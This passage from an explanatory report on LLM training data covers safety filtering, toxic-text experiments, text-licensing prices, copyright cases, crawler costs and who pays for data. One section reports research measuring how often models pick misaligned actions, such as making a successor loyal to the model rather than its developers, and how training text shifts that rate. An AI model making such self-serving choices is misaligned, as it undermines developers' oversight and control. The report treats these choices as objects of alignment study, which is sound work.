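Suppression increased the fine-tuning needed by a factor of 20, and the advantage grew with model size. But training a model this small on 2.09 million tokens takes less than a minute on one H100. These token counts are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, probably because a model can learn to predict typical medical prose long before it can answer specific questions.

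### Why compute cannot replace this filter

Very large models may do best without quality filtering, as Mohri and colleagues expect, but dangerous text is filtered to keep the model from learning what it teaches. More compute makes an unfiltered model better at the unwanted subject too, so scale increases the need for this filtering. Scale could also make the filter less effective, because Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a great deal from the few passages it misses.

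The break-even share does not apply to filtering out harmful text, which saves no training compute. A developer has to weigh the filter's cost against the harm it prevents, much of which would fall on the public. The filter would also cost more without quality filtering, because a developer who trained on the whole DCLM pool would have 63 times as much text to check for dangerous material.

Safety training after pretraining is much cheaper at first. Rathi and Radford ran RMU for 1,000 steps with small batches, while pretraining their biggest model took roughly 110,000 steps with larger batches. A developer can also repeat safety training when a new danger is discovered. If a pretraining filter misses a subject, fixing the mistake properly means training the model again. At the prices used earlier, that would cost $30,000 to $60,000 for a model like O'Brien and colleagues', and $0.6 to $2.8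 billion for one of the largest runs.

For that higher cost, a developer gets protection that is harder to undo. Undoing token removal in the 1.8-billion-parameter model took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, though undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Durability matters most to developers who publish their weights. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor requests and block dangerous answers, although users sometimes get around those defenses.

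A single filtered model also poorly serves people who need the removed knowledge for legitimate work, such as virologists. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that confines such knowledge to separate modules, so one training run produces versions of the model with and without it. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, the method performed as well as filtering, and it removed far more of the unwanted ability than filtering did when only part of the dangerous text was labeled.

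### When toxic text helps

Filtering out insults and hate speech can backfire. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives automatic toxicity ratings of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100.

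| Correction | Clean text only | With 10 percent 4chan text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Adding 4chan text to the training data made the uncorrected model more toxic but made every correction work better. Li and colleagues think this is because a model that has seen enough toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can change it with fewer side effects. Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text considerably, from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained with 4chan text. But weak steering of that model gave less toxic output than strong steering of the model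 trained without it, with a lower loss (2.65 against 2.88).

These were small models, and steering became less effective when the share of 4chan text rose above 10 percent. O'Brien and colleagues still take the result seriously. To reconcile it with their own, they suggest that filtering can remove detailed scientific knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and they suggest a model may need examples of such behavior to learn what to avoid.

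Developers can also rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes keeping the useful facts in a harmful document while adding context that presents the material as risky, and turning the worst documents into examples of refused requests. Models that began training on such text midway through pretraining were the safest in ordinary use.

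### Does text about AI shape a model's behavior?

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues tested whether models learn to behave that way from training on such text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. In one version they removed most of it, about 9 percent of the documents. In others they added about 1 percent synthetic text in which AI systems behaved well or badly.

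In thousands of imagined situations, the models then had to choose between two actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The table shows how often they chose the bad action. Tice and colleagues had written synthetic documents about the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Training text | Situations in the synthetic text | Other situations |
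| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. After identical safety training, and with the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose badly less often than the unfiltered model, 9 percent of the time compared with 34 percent.

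The method needs little extra compute. Adding 500 million synthetic tokens at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. At the writing rates given earlier, producing that much text would take 15 to 440 GPU-hours, compared with 20,000 for the training run. The loss of ability is less certain. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points, which Tice and colleagues consider minor. But scores on two of the tests fell by 11 points when the synthetic text was present throughout. The team trained each version only once, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

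Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested a similar method on models with up to 110 billion parameters, adding up to 1 billion tokens of such text late in training. The method could steer a model's motives when later training left them ambiguous, but the effect disappeared when a tiny fraction of the fine-tuning examples suggested a different motive.

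## What do AI companies pay to license text, and does it buy quality?

AI companies pay the largest news publishers and online forums tens of millions of dollars a year for text, and at least one book publisher has licensed titles at $5,000 each. Licensing a book at that price costs about 40,000 times as much as training a large model on it once. Legal risk and the need for current information explain these prices better than any measured gain in quality.

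### Who sells text, and for how much

Text has no standard price, and buyers and sellers negotiate most licenses in private. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) compiles 78 deals from company filings, announcements and press reports. The deals date from 2020 to 2025 and cover images, music, video and medical records as well as text.

They distinguish five ways of pricing data. Some sellers charge per unit, such as a book, a song or a minute of video. Others charge a flat fee for access to a whole collection, usually for a limited time. A buyer can also pay a company to label or clean existing data, or commission people to create new data. The fifth is free public data such as Common Crawl, which limits what anyone can charge for similar material.

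Most large text deals use a flat fee. The table lists reported prices, nearly all from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. The price of News Corp's deal with Meta comes from Davies (2026), *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*.

| Seller | Buyer | Text | Reported price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Nonfiction books | $5,000 per title |
| News Corp | OpenAI | News articles and archives | Over $250 million for five years |
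| News Corp | Meta | News articles | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes and sports | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | Magazines | At least $16 million a year |
| Wiley | Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Perplexity | Scientific publications | $23 million |
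| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | Academic journals and textbooks | About $10 million |

Some of these prices are less precise than they look. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its services, which cost OpenAI less than the same amount in cash. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list that deal as exclusive, but News Corp signed with Meta less than two years later, so the exclusivity must have been limited. Most other licenses are explicitly non-exclusive, so a publisher can sell the same archive several times.

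The number of deals is still growing. Rob Kelly, who hosts a podcast about media and AI, had counted 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Meta was a late buyer, signing seven multi-year deals in December 2025. Davies reports that it has since added Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*. An executive at People Inc. (formerly Dotdash Meredith) described its agreement with Meta as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal."

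These sums are small for the buyers. The five deals in the table with a yearly price total about $200 million a year, counting a fifth of News Corp's OpenAI contract. Anthropic alone spent 28 times that on compute in the second quarter of 2026.

### License cost and training cost per token

A book of 130,000 tokens licensed for $5,000 costs about 3.8 cents per token. The cost of training on a token depends on the number of active parameters, the ones that the model uses for each token. With 100 billion of them, one pass over one token takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An H100-class chip running at 35 percent of its peak speed does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost is

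(6 × 10¹¹) / (1.25 × 10¹⁸) × $2 ≈ $0.000001

or about a millionth of a dollar. Training on the whole book once costs about 13 cents.

Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $14 million. That money would license about 2,900 books, or 0.0025 percent of the training text. A trillion tokens of books at this price would cost $38 billion, more than ten times the estimated cost of the largest known training run. Licensed books can therefore be only a small part of a pretraining corpus unless the price falls sharply.

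Reuse lowers the license cost per training token, because the fee stays the same however often the developer trains on the book. Press reports in 2024 said the HarperCollins license lasts three years. A large company might train ten models in that time, counting small ones, and train each one on every book for four epochs.

| Use of the license | License cost per token processed | Compared with the cost of training |
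| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, one epoch | 3.8 cents | 40,000 times |
| One model, four epochs | 1 cent | 10,000 times |
| Ten models, four epochs each | 0.1 cents | 1,000 times |

Larger models narrow the gap further. With a trillion active parameters, training costs ten times as much per token, and the ratio in the last row falls to 100.

Even so, a book license is very unlikely to pay for itself by saving compute. If the developer trains one model with 100 billion active parameters, the book would have to replace 5.2 billion tokens of other text without making the model worse. If the developer trains ten such models, the book would have to replace 520 million tokens in each, or about 4,000 books' worth. A license makes more sense if the book contains something the model could not learn from any amount of free text, or if the developer has a reason to pay other than training efficiency.

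Flat-fee deals may be much cheaper per token, but outsiders can't tell, because the companies don't publish how much text the deals cover. If Google got 100 billion useful tokens a year from Reddit, it would pay 0.06 cents for each.

### How the law sets the price

How much a developer will pay to license text depends partly on the legal risk of using it without a license. In the United States, that risk depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors, and the two that matter most in AI cases are whether the copying serves a new purpose, which makes it "transformative," and whether it harms the market for the original. If training is fair use, a developer needs a lawful copy of a book but no license.

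Judge William Alsup took that view in June 2025, in a suit three authors brought against Anthropic. He ruled that training on books was fair use and that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But he found that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites.

Under that ruling, a developer could buy a used book for perhaps $20, scan it and train on it. That is about 0.015 cents per token, one 250th of the price of a $5,000 license. Scanning adds some cost, and a license may come with a cleaner file, but neither comes close to explaining the difference in price. Most of it seems to be a payment for legal certainty, since other judges may disagree with Alsup.

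Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, claimants are due to receive about 70 percent of each award in late November and the rest after Anthropic's last payment into the fund.

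The $3,000 per book settles claims over past copying and does not buy a license for future models, so it is not the market price of a book. It is better compared with the damages Anthropic risked at trial. US law allows between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 482,000 books, the possible total ran from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic paid roughly four times the minimum and 2 percent of the maximum, and none of these figures depends on how much the books improved its models.

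Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training. Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in favor of Meta, but mainly because the 13 authors who sued offered too little evidence of harm. Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances because a model can flood the market with writing that competes with the originals, a theory lawyers call market dilution.

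License deals can also affect whether training counts as fair use. Once some developers pay for training text, a copyright owner can argue that unpaid training costs it a fee. This argument is circular, because the owner has lost a fee only if the law required one. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected it.

Another court had accepted a version of it in February 2025, in a case against Ross Intelligence, a legal search startup. Ross had trained its system on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the trial court found that Ross had harmed Thomson Reuters' market for legal AI training data, which counted heavily against fair use. If more courts reason this way, each new license will strengthen the next publisher's case, and AI companies will have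 a reason to avoid calling their payments training licenses.

A federal appeals court upheld the result on September 29, 2026. It held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). The court called the use "minimally transformative at best," according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

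This is the first appeals ruling on fair use in AI training, but it may not carry over to chatbots. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) points out that Ross's system did not generate text and that it competed with Westlaw more directly than chatbots compete with most of the works they learn from. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect pending suits to test its reasoning almost immediately.

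The most important of those suits combines claims by the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the court had received 56 outside briefs by early November. The US government has told the court that training is fair use.

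The sums at stake are far larger than any license fee. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works. Even the minimum award of $750 for each would come to $8.1 billion. (A court could count far fewer works, because the law treats a compilation, such as an issue of a newspaper, as a single work.)

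A pending decision like this can raise or lower prices. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, Pachal (2026) argues that it has slowed the market for training data, since nobody wants to build a payment system for something a court may soon declare free. But the same uncertainty gives a cautious company a reason to buy. If it sees a one-in-five chance of having to pay $3,000 for a book, it should be willing to pay up to $600 to remove that risk, even if the book adds nothing to the model.

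Owners can also use lawsuits to start a negotiation. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its suit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). Kelly expects the Times to do the same before OpenAI goes public. Owners are still filing suits, and Harfield (2026) counts eight new ones in a single month in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

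### Are buyers paying for quality?

Buyers don't seem to price pretraining text by its effect on a model. HarperCollins received the same $5,000 for each title, although some books would help a model much more than others. Wikipedia is a standard source of factual text, but it costs nothing to license because anyone may reuse its articles. Reddit can charge $60 million a year for its posts because it controls access to the site. The posts vary widely in quality, though some are valuable, including the explanations that helped train the DCLM filter.

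Companies pay for quality when they commission new work. Mercor, which supplies expert labor, had revenue of about $450 million a year in 2025, more than twice the yearly total of the five text deals above. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a market in which pretraining uses large amounts of mostly public text, while later stages use small, carefully made datasets at premium prices.

Publishers' main advantage over a free web crawl is that they keep producing new text. A developer could buy an archive with a single payment because its contents are fixed. An annual fee makes more sense for articles that don't exist yet, which a chatbot will need to answer questions about the latest news.

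The deals have been moving in that direction. According to The Media Copilot, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training rights. In 2026, by Kelly's count, training is the main emphasis in 40 to 50 percent of deals. A deal can include training rights without emphasizing them, so the change may be smaller than it looks. In the newer kind of deal, the company pays for access when a model answers a question. Its system looks up a current article and places it in the model's input, and the model writes an answer from it.

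The terms for this kind of access vary. Amazon pays the British publisher Reach a fee that depends on use. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a button in the chatbot's answer that lets a user request a quote from a plumber, so Yelp gains customers as well as any fee. David Buttle, a publishing consultant whom Davies interviewed, thinks Condé Nast's product and lifestyle articles could support Meta's shopping features.

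The law probably explains part of the shift. AI companies have a weaker fair-use argument when an answer repeats an article than when a model trains on it. The Justice Department, which supports OpenAI on training, conceded that an output reproducing a copyrighted work may not be transformative. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told the court that training is likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. Pachal quotes a document from the Times lawsuit in which the head of ChatGPT described OpenAI's products as "largely substitutive," which comes close to admitting that they take readers from the original sources.

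But publishers have not gained much power over the price. Pachal describes data brokers who scrape web pages and sell the contents to AI companies and others, a business worth perhaps $1 billion a year. He also cites the media analyst Brian Morrissey's argument that most articles are too easy to replace. A chatbot needs only one good enchilada recipe, for example, so the owner of the second-best one can charge almost nothing.

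Access to licensed text at answer time can make a model more reliable, because a model that can read an article does not need to have memorized it. This helps most with recent events and the obscure facts that models recall poorly. But this spending does not improve what the model learned in training, and the company has to keep paying for as long as it wants the access.

### What licensed text adds to a model

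No public data connects the datasets a company licenses to the performance of its models. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas would like to compare each company's datasets with its models' performance and its revenue, but companies do not release that information. Researchers have tested the question only indirectly, either by training models without unlicensed text or by adding books to the training data to see what changes.

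The Common Pile is the best-known test of training without unlicensed text. In 2025 Kandpal and co-authors collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licenses that let anyone reuse it. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute. They did well on tests of knowledge and code but less well on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, perhaps because openly licensed collections contain little casual writing about everyday life.

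The experiment shows that a developer can match a 2023 model using text that requires neither license fees nor reliance on fair use. That standard is modest, since filtering and rewriting have improved training text considerably since 2023. The supply of such text is also limited, and the longer run already had to repeat some sources many times. Because the Common Pile contains no paid text, it provides little evidence about the value of paying for text.

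The authors' suit against Meta produced evidence about books. An expert witness for the company reported that adding a single book to the training text changed benchmark scores by less than 0.06 percent, no more than random noise. Business Insider reported in 2025 on internal experiments in which Meta replaced part of a model's usual training text with pirated books. Scores rose by around 5 percent on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations.

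Both results can be true. Suppose the internal experiments used 5,000 books, which together raised a score by 5 percent. The average book then contributed 0.001 percent, far too little to detect by adding one book. A single author therefore has almost no bargaining power, although a developer that lost access to all books would notice the difference.

At $5,000 each, those 5,000 books would cost $25 million. Scoring the pages for FineWeb-Edu cost less than $20,000 in GPU time and raised a small model's MMLU score by 4 points. The tests and models are too different for an exact comparison, but at these prices a developer should filter its free text before licensing books to raise benchmark scores.

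The most direct public test of whether copyrighted text improves a model comes from Norway. In 2024 de la Rosa and co-authors trained Norwegian language models with and without material that publishers control, partly to inform a scheme for paying authors. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve performance across a range of tasks, but adding fiction seemed to make it worse. Norwegian has far less free text on the web than English, so good books and newspapers probably help a Norwegian model more than an English one. The result for fiction may depend on the tests, since few benchmarks measure how well a model writes stories. HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft covers only nonfiction, which is consistent with the Norwegian result, but neither company has published evidence of how the books affected Microsoft's models.

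## Who bears the cost of making and cleaning training data?

Writers, and whoever paid them at the time, have borne most of the cost of making pretraining text. AI companies pay for much of the cleaning. Websites pay to serve their pages to crawlers, the programs that collect text from the web. Publishers get some money back through licensing, but little of it reaches individual writers.

### What would the text cost to write?

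Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what developers would have spent if they had hired people to write their training text from scratch. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they found that the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

They assume that a person writes 30 words a minute, or 1,800 an hour, and earns $3.85 an hour:

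cost = (number of words / 1,800) × $3.85

Each word then costs about a fifth of a cent. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens for about $5.58 million. Counting every token as a word gives:

- Time: 14.8 trillion / 1,800 = 8.2 billion hours
- Cost: 8.2 billion × $3.85 = $31.7 billion
- Ratio to training cost: $31.7 billion / $5.58 million = about 5,700

Kandpal and Raffel give a ratio of about 6,000 for this model, well above their general range. A token is closer to three quarters of an English word, and using that figure would lower the cost to about $24 billion and the ratio to 4,300.

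For GPT-4 the ratio is only about 300, largely because the model cost far more to train. The ratio therefore depends on the cost of training as well as the amount of text. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 41 trillion tokens, the earlier example for the largest models, the text would cost about $66 billion to write, which is 24 to 110 times the estimated cost of the run.

The assumed wage is very low, and the assumed pace leaves no time for research or revision. At these rates, writing a 130,000-token book takes 54 hours and costs $209, while HarperCollins received $5,000 for a license to one book.

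### Is that what developers owe?

An archive's replacement cost can differ greatly from its market price. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, priced its archive in an interview for AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026). A data broker lists scraped news articles at $250 per 100,000, or a quarter of a cent each. The table compares that price with two other ways of valuing the archive's 10,000 articles. The middle row assumes 800 words per article.

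| Method | Value of the archive |
| --- | --- |
| Data broker's list price | $25 |
| Writing it again at Kandpal and Raffel's rates | $17,000 |
| What the publisher spent on it | Millions of dollars |

A buyer who can get a copy for a quarter of a cent has little reason to pay more. But the broker's price covers only the copying, so it could not fund new articles.

Another objection is that people wrote most of this text for other reasons. Newspapers paid reporters to attract readers, universities paid researchers, and forum users wanted to help someone or win an argument. They would have spent the same money and time if nobody had ever trained a model. Wikipedia's volunteers and most academic authors never depended on advertising, so Purcell goes too far in arguing that advertisers funded nearly everything in the training text. The objection is weaker for new writing. If a chatbot answers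 questions that used to bring readers to a website, the income that paid for the original work shrinks.

Many of the models in the study were trained on text from Common Crawl, so adding up their writing costs would count the same pages repeatedly. If 50 models that each cost as much to train as DeepSeek-V3 split the cost of writing its training text equally, each share would be about $470 million, still 85 times the cost of training one of them. Kandpal and Raffel do not discuss this sharing.

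To address the concern that their estimate is inflated, Kandpal and Raffel use wages they consider highly conservative. Their main claim is about what developers should pay, so today's low market prices do not refute it. They see the gap between the value of the text and its writers' pay as the problem, and call the unpaid cost "a significant financial liability for LLM providers." Calling it a liability is hard to accept in full, because the labor needed to replace a text does not by itself create a debt to its author. The estimate is more convincing as a measure of how much human work developers received for free. Kandpal and Raffel end by proposing research that could make fairer payment possible.

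### Who receives the license money?

Most of the money goes to companies that control large collections of text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major data deals and report that only 7 pay the original creators. They say the other 17 reward only intermediaries, but their table lists only 9 deals as not paying creators. It lists 8 as paying them and 7 as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. One of the 8 is Anthropic's settlement with authors, which may explain why the text counts only 7.

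Of the 7 deals, four are for music or video, and one is Mercor's business of hiring experts to produce new work. Only two license writers' existing work. HarperCollins splits its $5,000 per title equally with the author. *Le Monde* gives its journalists 25 percent of the revenue from its AI deals, a share that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit to union pressure.

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) includes a longer list of 73 deals. Only 6 mention sharing revenue with the people or companies that supplied the data. Three of these cover images, voices or music, two share revenue with news publishers, which may or may not pass it on to reporters, and the sixth is again the HarperCollins deal.

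Of the 73 deals, 57 have no disclosed amount. The other 16 total $677.3 million, and Jia and colleagues say that creators' documented royalties round to zero. That is partly because five of the six revenue-sharing deals have no public figure. Their list also does not count *Le Monde*'s deal as sharing revenue. They acknowledge that the list covers only public deals and leans toward large, English-language and American ones.

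Their starkest example is Reddit, which they say earned $203 million from data licenses by early 2024 and paid its users nothing. Reddit's share prospectus described that sum as the total value of contracts lasting two to three years, so most of the money had yet to arrive. Users did receive none of it, but they had used the site for free, and each stood to gain little. If 100 million users split the $60 million Google pays each year, each would get 60 cents a year.

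Jia and colleagues blame three problems that reinforce one another. Copies of a text lose the record of who wrote it, scattered writers have no bargaining power, and buyers pay a lump sum that does not grow if the text proves useful. They propose a marketplace, not yet built, that would estimate a dataset's value by training small models on it, record its sources, and divide the revenue among contributors.

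Dividing revenue according to contribution would be difficult even with good records. One method, TRAK, estimates how strongly each training text influenced a given output. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) shows that the company that owes the money can manipulate such estimates by training the model further on the authors' work or making it unlearn selected copyright-free text. Either technique can shift credit toward text the company doesn't have to pay for. In one demonstration, a model kept writing passages in the style of *Star Wars*, but TRAK attributed them to Shakespeare.

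Paying creators for training data can also change how they earn a living. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) modeled a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells creators' work alongside AI-generated work. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to protect creators' sales, because creators who leave take their data with them. If it shares its AI revenue with creators, it can keep their data without protecting their sales. It then raises the price of human work, and more customers choose the AI version.

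In the model, the lower-quality creator loses all her sales and earns money only from her data. Both creators are better off than they would be without compensation, while customers are worse off. The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data, which a writer can't do once her pages are in every developer's archive.

### Websites and crawler traffic

Websites long accepted crawlers because search engines sent readers back. According to Cloudflare figures in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages in mid-2025 for every visitor Google sent to a site. OpenAI's crawler fetched about 1,700, and Anthropic's about 73,000. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports that Anthropic's ratio has since fallen to about 3,000, although the owner of PatronView, a small site, measured 35,000 there.

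These ratios don't show what the traffic costs. The best account of that is the Wikimedia Foundation's *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025). The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centers near its readers, but a request for a rarely read page has to go to a central data center, which costs much more. Human readers mostly request popular pages, while crawlers go through everything. Bots account for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. By those figures, the average bot page view creates about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a human one.

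Not all of this comes from collecting pretraining text. Mueller and colleagues also report that the bandwidth used for downloading images, video and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, which they attribute largely to bots gathering pictures for AI models. An editor of Wikipedia's community newspaper pointed out that the foundation offers bulk downloads of its text but had not offered them for its media files in over a decade, so bots had no better way to get those files. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape text they could have downloaded in bulk.

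Small sites are less able to handle the load. In May 2024, one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of compressed pages from Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals. The site's *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) puts the bandwidth bill at over $5,000. A bug in the crawler caused the downloads, and Read the Docs was discussing repayment with the company behind the crawler. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI crawlers and other bots made up 80 to 95 percent of the traffic in its study. Blocking them cut the estimated load on the server by 94 percent over 20 days.

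A few thousand dollars is trivial for an AI company, but a volunteer project may have no budget for it, and staff also lose time fighting bots. Museums, libraries and archives often notice the bots only when their sites slow down or fail. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) found that bots were disrupting many, but not all, online collections, and that the usual traffic software counts bots poorly.

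Such accounts cannot be added up into a total, and sites with serious trouble are the most likely to publish them. AI bots make up 13 percent of web traffic, according to 51Degrees data reported in Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026). Their visits grew by more than 60 percent in a year. Some of these bots fetch pages to answer a user's question rather than to collect training data. Of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify in June 2026, 52 percent were for training (*terms.txt*, 2026).

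### Who funds shared datasets?

Companies duplicate much of this crawling because each collects the same pages for itself. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, collects pages once and lets anyone copy them. The family foundation of its founder, Gil Elbaz, paid for most of its early work, and Amazon stores the archive for free. *The Atlantic* reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each given Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. By comparison, News Corp's license with Meta is worth up to $50 million a year, 200 times the size of either donation.

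Other organizations pay to turn the raw crawl into usable training text. Ai2, the nonprofit research institute that developed Olmo 3, began with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its work on open models, about half from each. Hugging Face is a company whose investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which sell chips or cloud computing and gain when more people train models. At the prices used earlier, the GPU time for FineWeb's test models and for scoring FineWeb-Edu cost $129,000 to $258,000. Hugging Face paid for this and the researchers' wages, and released both datasets for free.

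The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, has an income of about $27 million a year, according to *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026). Anthropic spent that much on compute about every eleven hours in the second quarter of 2026.

### Annotators and experts

Annotators label or grade text so that a model can learn from their judgments. Kandpal and Raffel put annotators' pay in 2023 at $1 to $50 an hour.

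One of the best-documented cases of poor conditions arose when OpenAI needed labeled examples of violent, hateful and sexual text to train a filter to detect such material. *Time* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya read passages describing murder, torture and child sexual abuse. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Four workers told the magazine that the job had left them mentally scarred. Sama said it had offered them counseling.

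Models now do much of the grading for pretraining filters. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 graded 460,000 pages. At one minute per page, people would have taken about 7,700 hours to do this, at a cost of between $7,700 and $383,000 at the wages above. Using a model spares people the most disturbing reading but removes paid work.

Human work on training data has shifted toward experts, who contribute to the later stages of training. Mercor said in 2025 that its experts earned an average of more than $85 an hour, over 40 times what Sama's workers took home. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe the usual arrangement as an hourly rate for the expert plus a markup for the platform. Experts can get these terms because companies need work they haven't done yet, whereas writers whose text is already online can no longer withhold it.

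### AI companies and their users

AI companies pay for licenses and for the computing, engineers and failed experiments behind their own curation. According to a count cited by Purcell, the major AI companies have committed roughly $3 billion to about 50 publisher deals since 2023. That is an eighth of the $24 billion it would cost to pay people $3.85 an hour to write DeepSeek-V3's training text, and it is spread over several years and many models. Some of the money also buys access to articles that models use when answering questions.

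When curation misses errors, users lose time checking answers or act on false ones. Companies' terms of service usually make users responsible for the checking.

There is no good estimate of what these errors cost, but the total could be large even if each error costs very little. If a model answers a billion questions a day, 1 percent of the answers are wrong, and each wrong answer wastes one minute, users lose about 167,000 hours a day. Even at Kandpal and Raffel's wage of $3.85 an hour, that comes to $234 million a year, slightly more than the yearly total of the five license deals described earlier. Better training text would prevent only some of these errors.

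### Who loses when websites shut crawlers out?

Many websites have responded by blocking crawlers. Cloudflare, which handles over 16 percent of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. *Towards an Agent-First Web* reports that over the next six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, warn that the most valuable material, usually written by people, is also the most likely to be withheld. If so, blocking reduces both the amount and the average quality of free text.

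The blocks also affect organizations that do not train models. More than 340 American news sites, most of them local, have moved to block the Internet Archive's crawlers, according to Fines Schlumberger. The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive for free, but none has produced evidence that this has happened. Historians and reporters lose a record that may exist nowhere else, since 38 percent of web pages from 2013 had disappeared ten years later. The archive's director says that a senior researcher at the *New York Times*, which blocks the archive, uses it to find documents the newspaper no longer has.

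Large AI companies can cope better than most when sites restrict crawling, because they already hold copies of older pages and can afford licenses. Google has a further advantage because its crawler collects pages for both search and AI products. A site that blocks it risks disappearing from the search engine that supplies about 88 percent of referral traffic. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare estimates that Google can see about twice as much of the web as other leading AI companies. University groups and nonprofits have neither the money nor the leverage, so they depend most on text that stays open.

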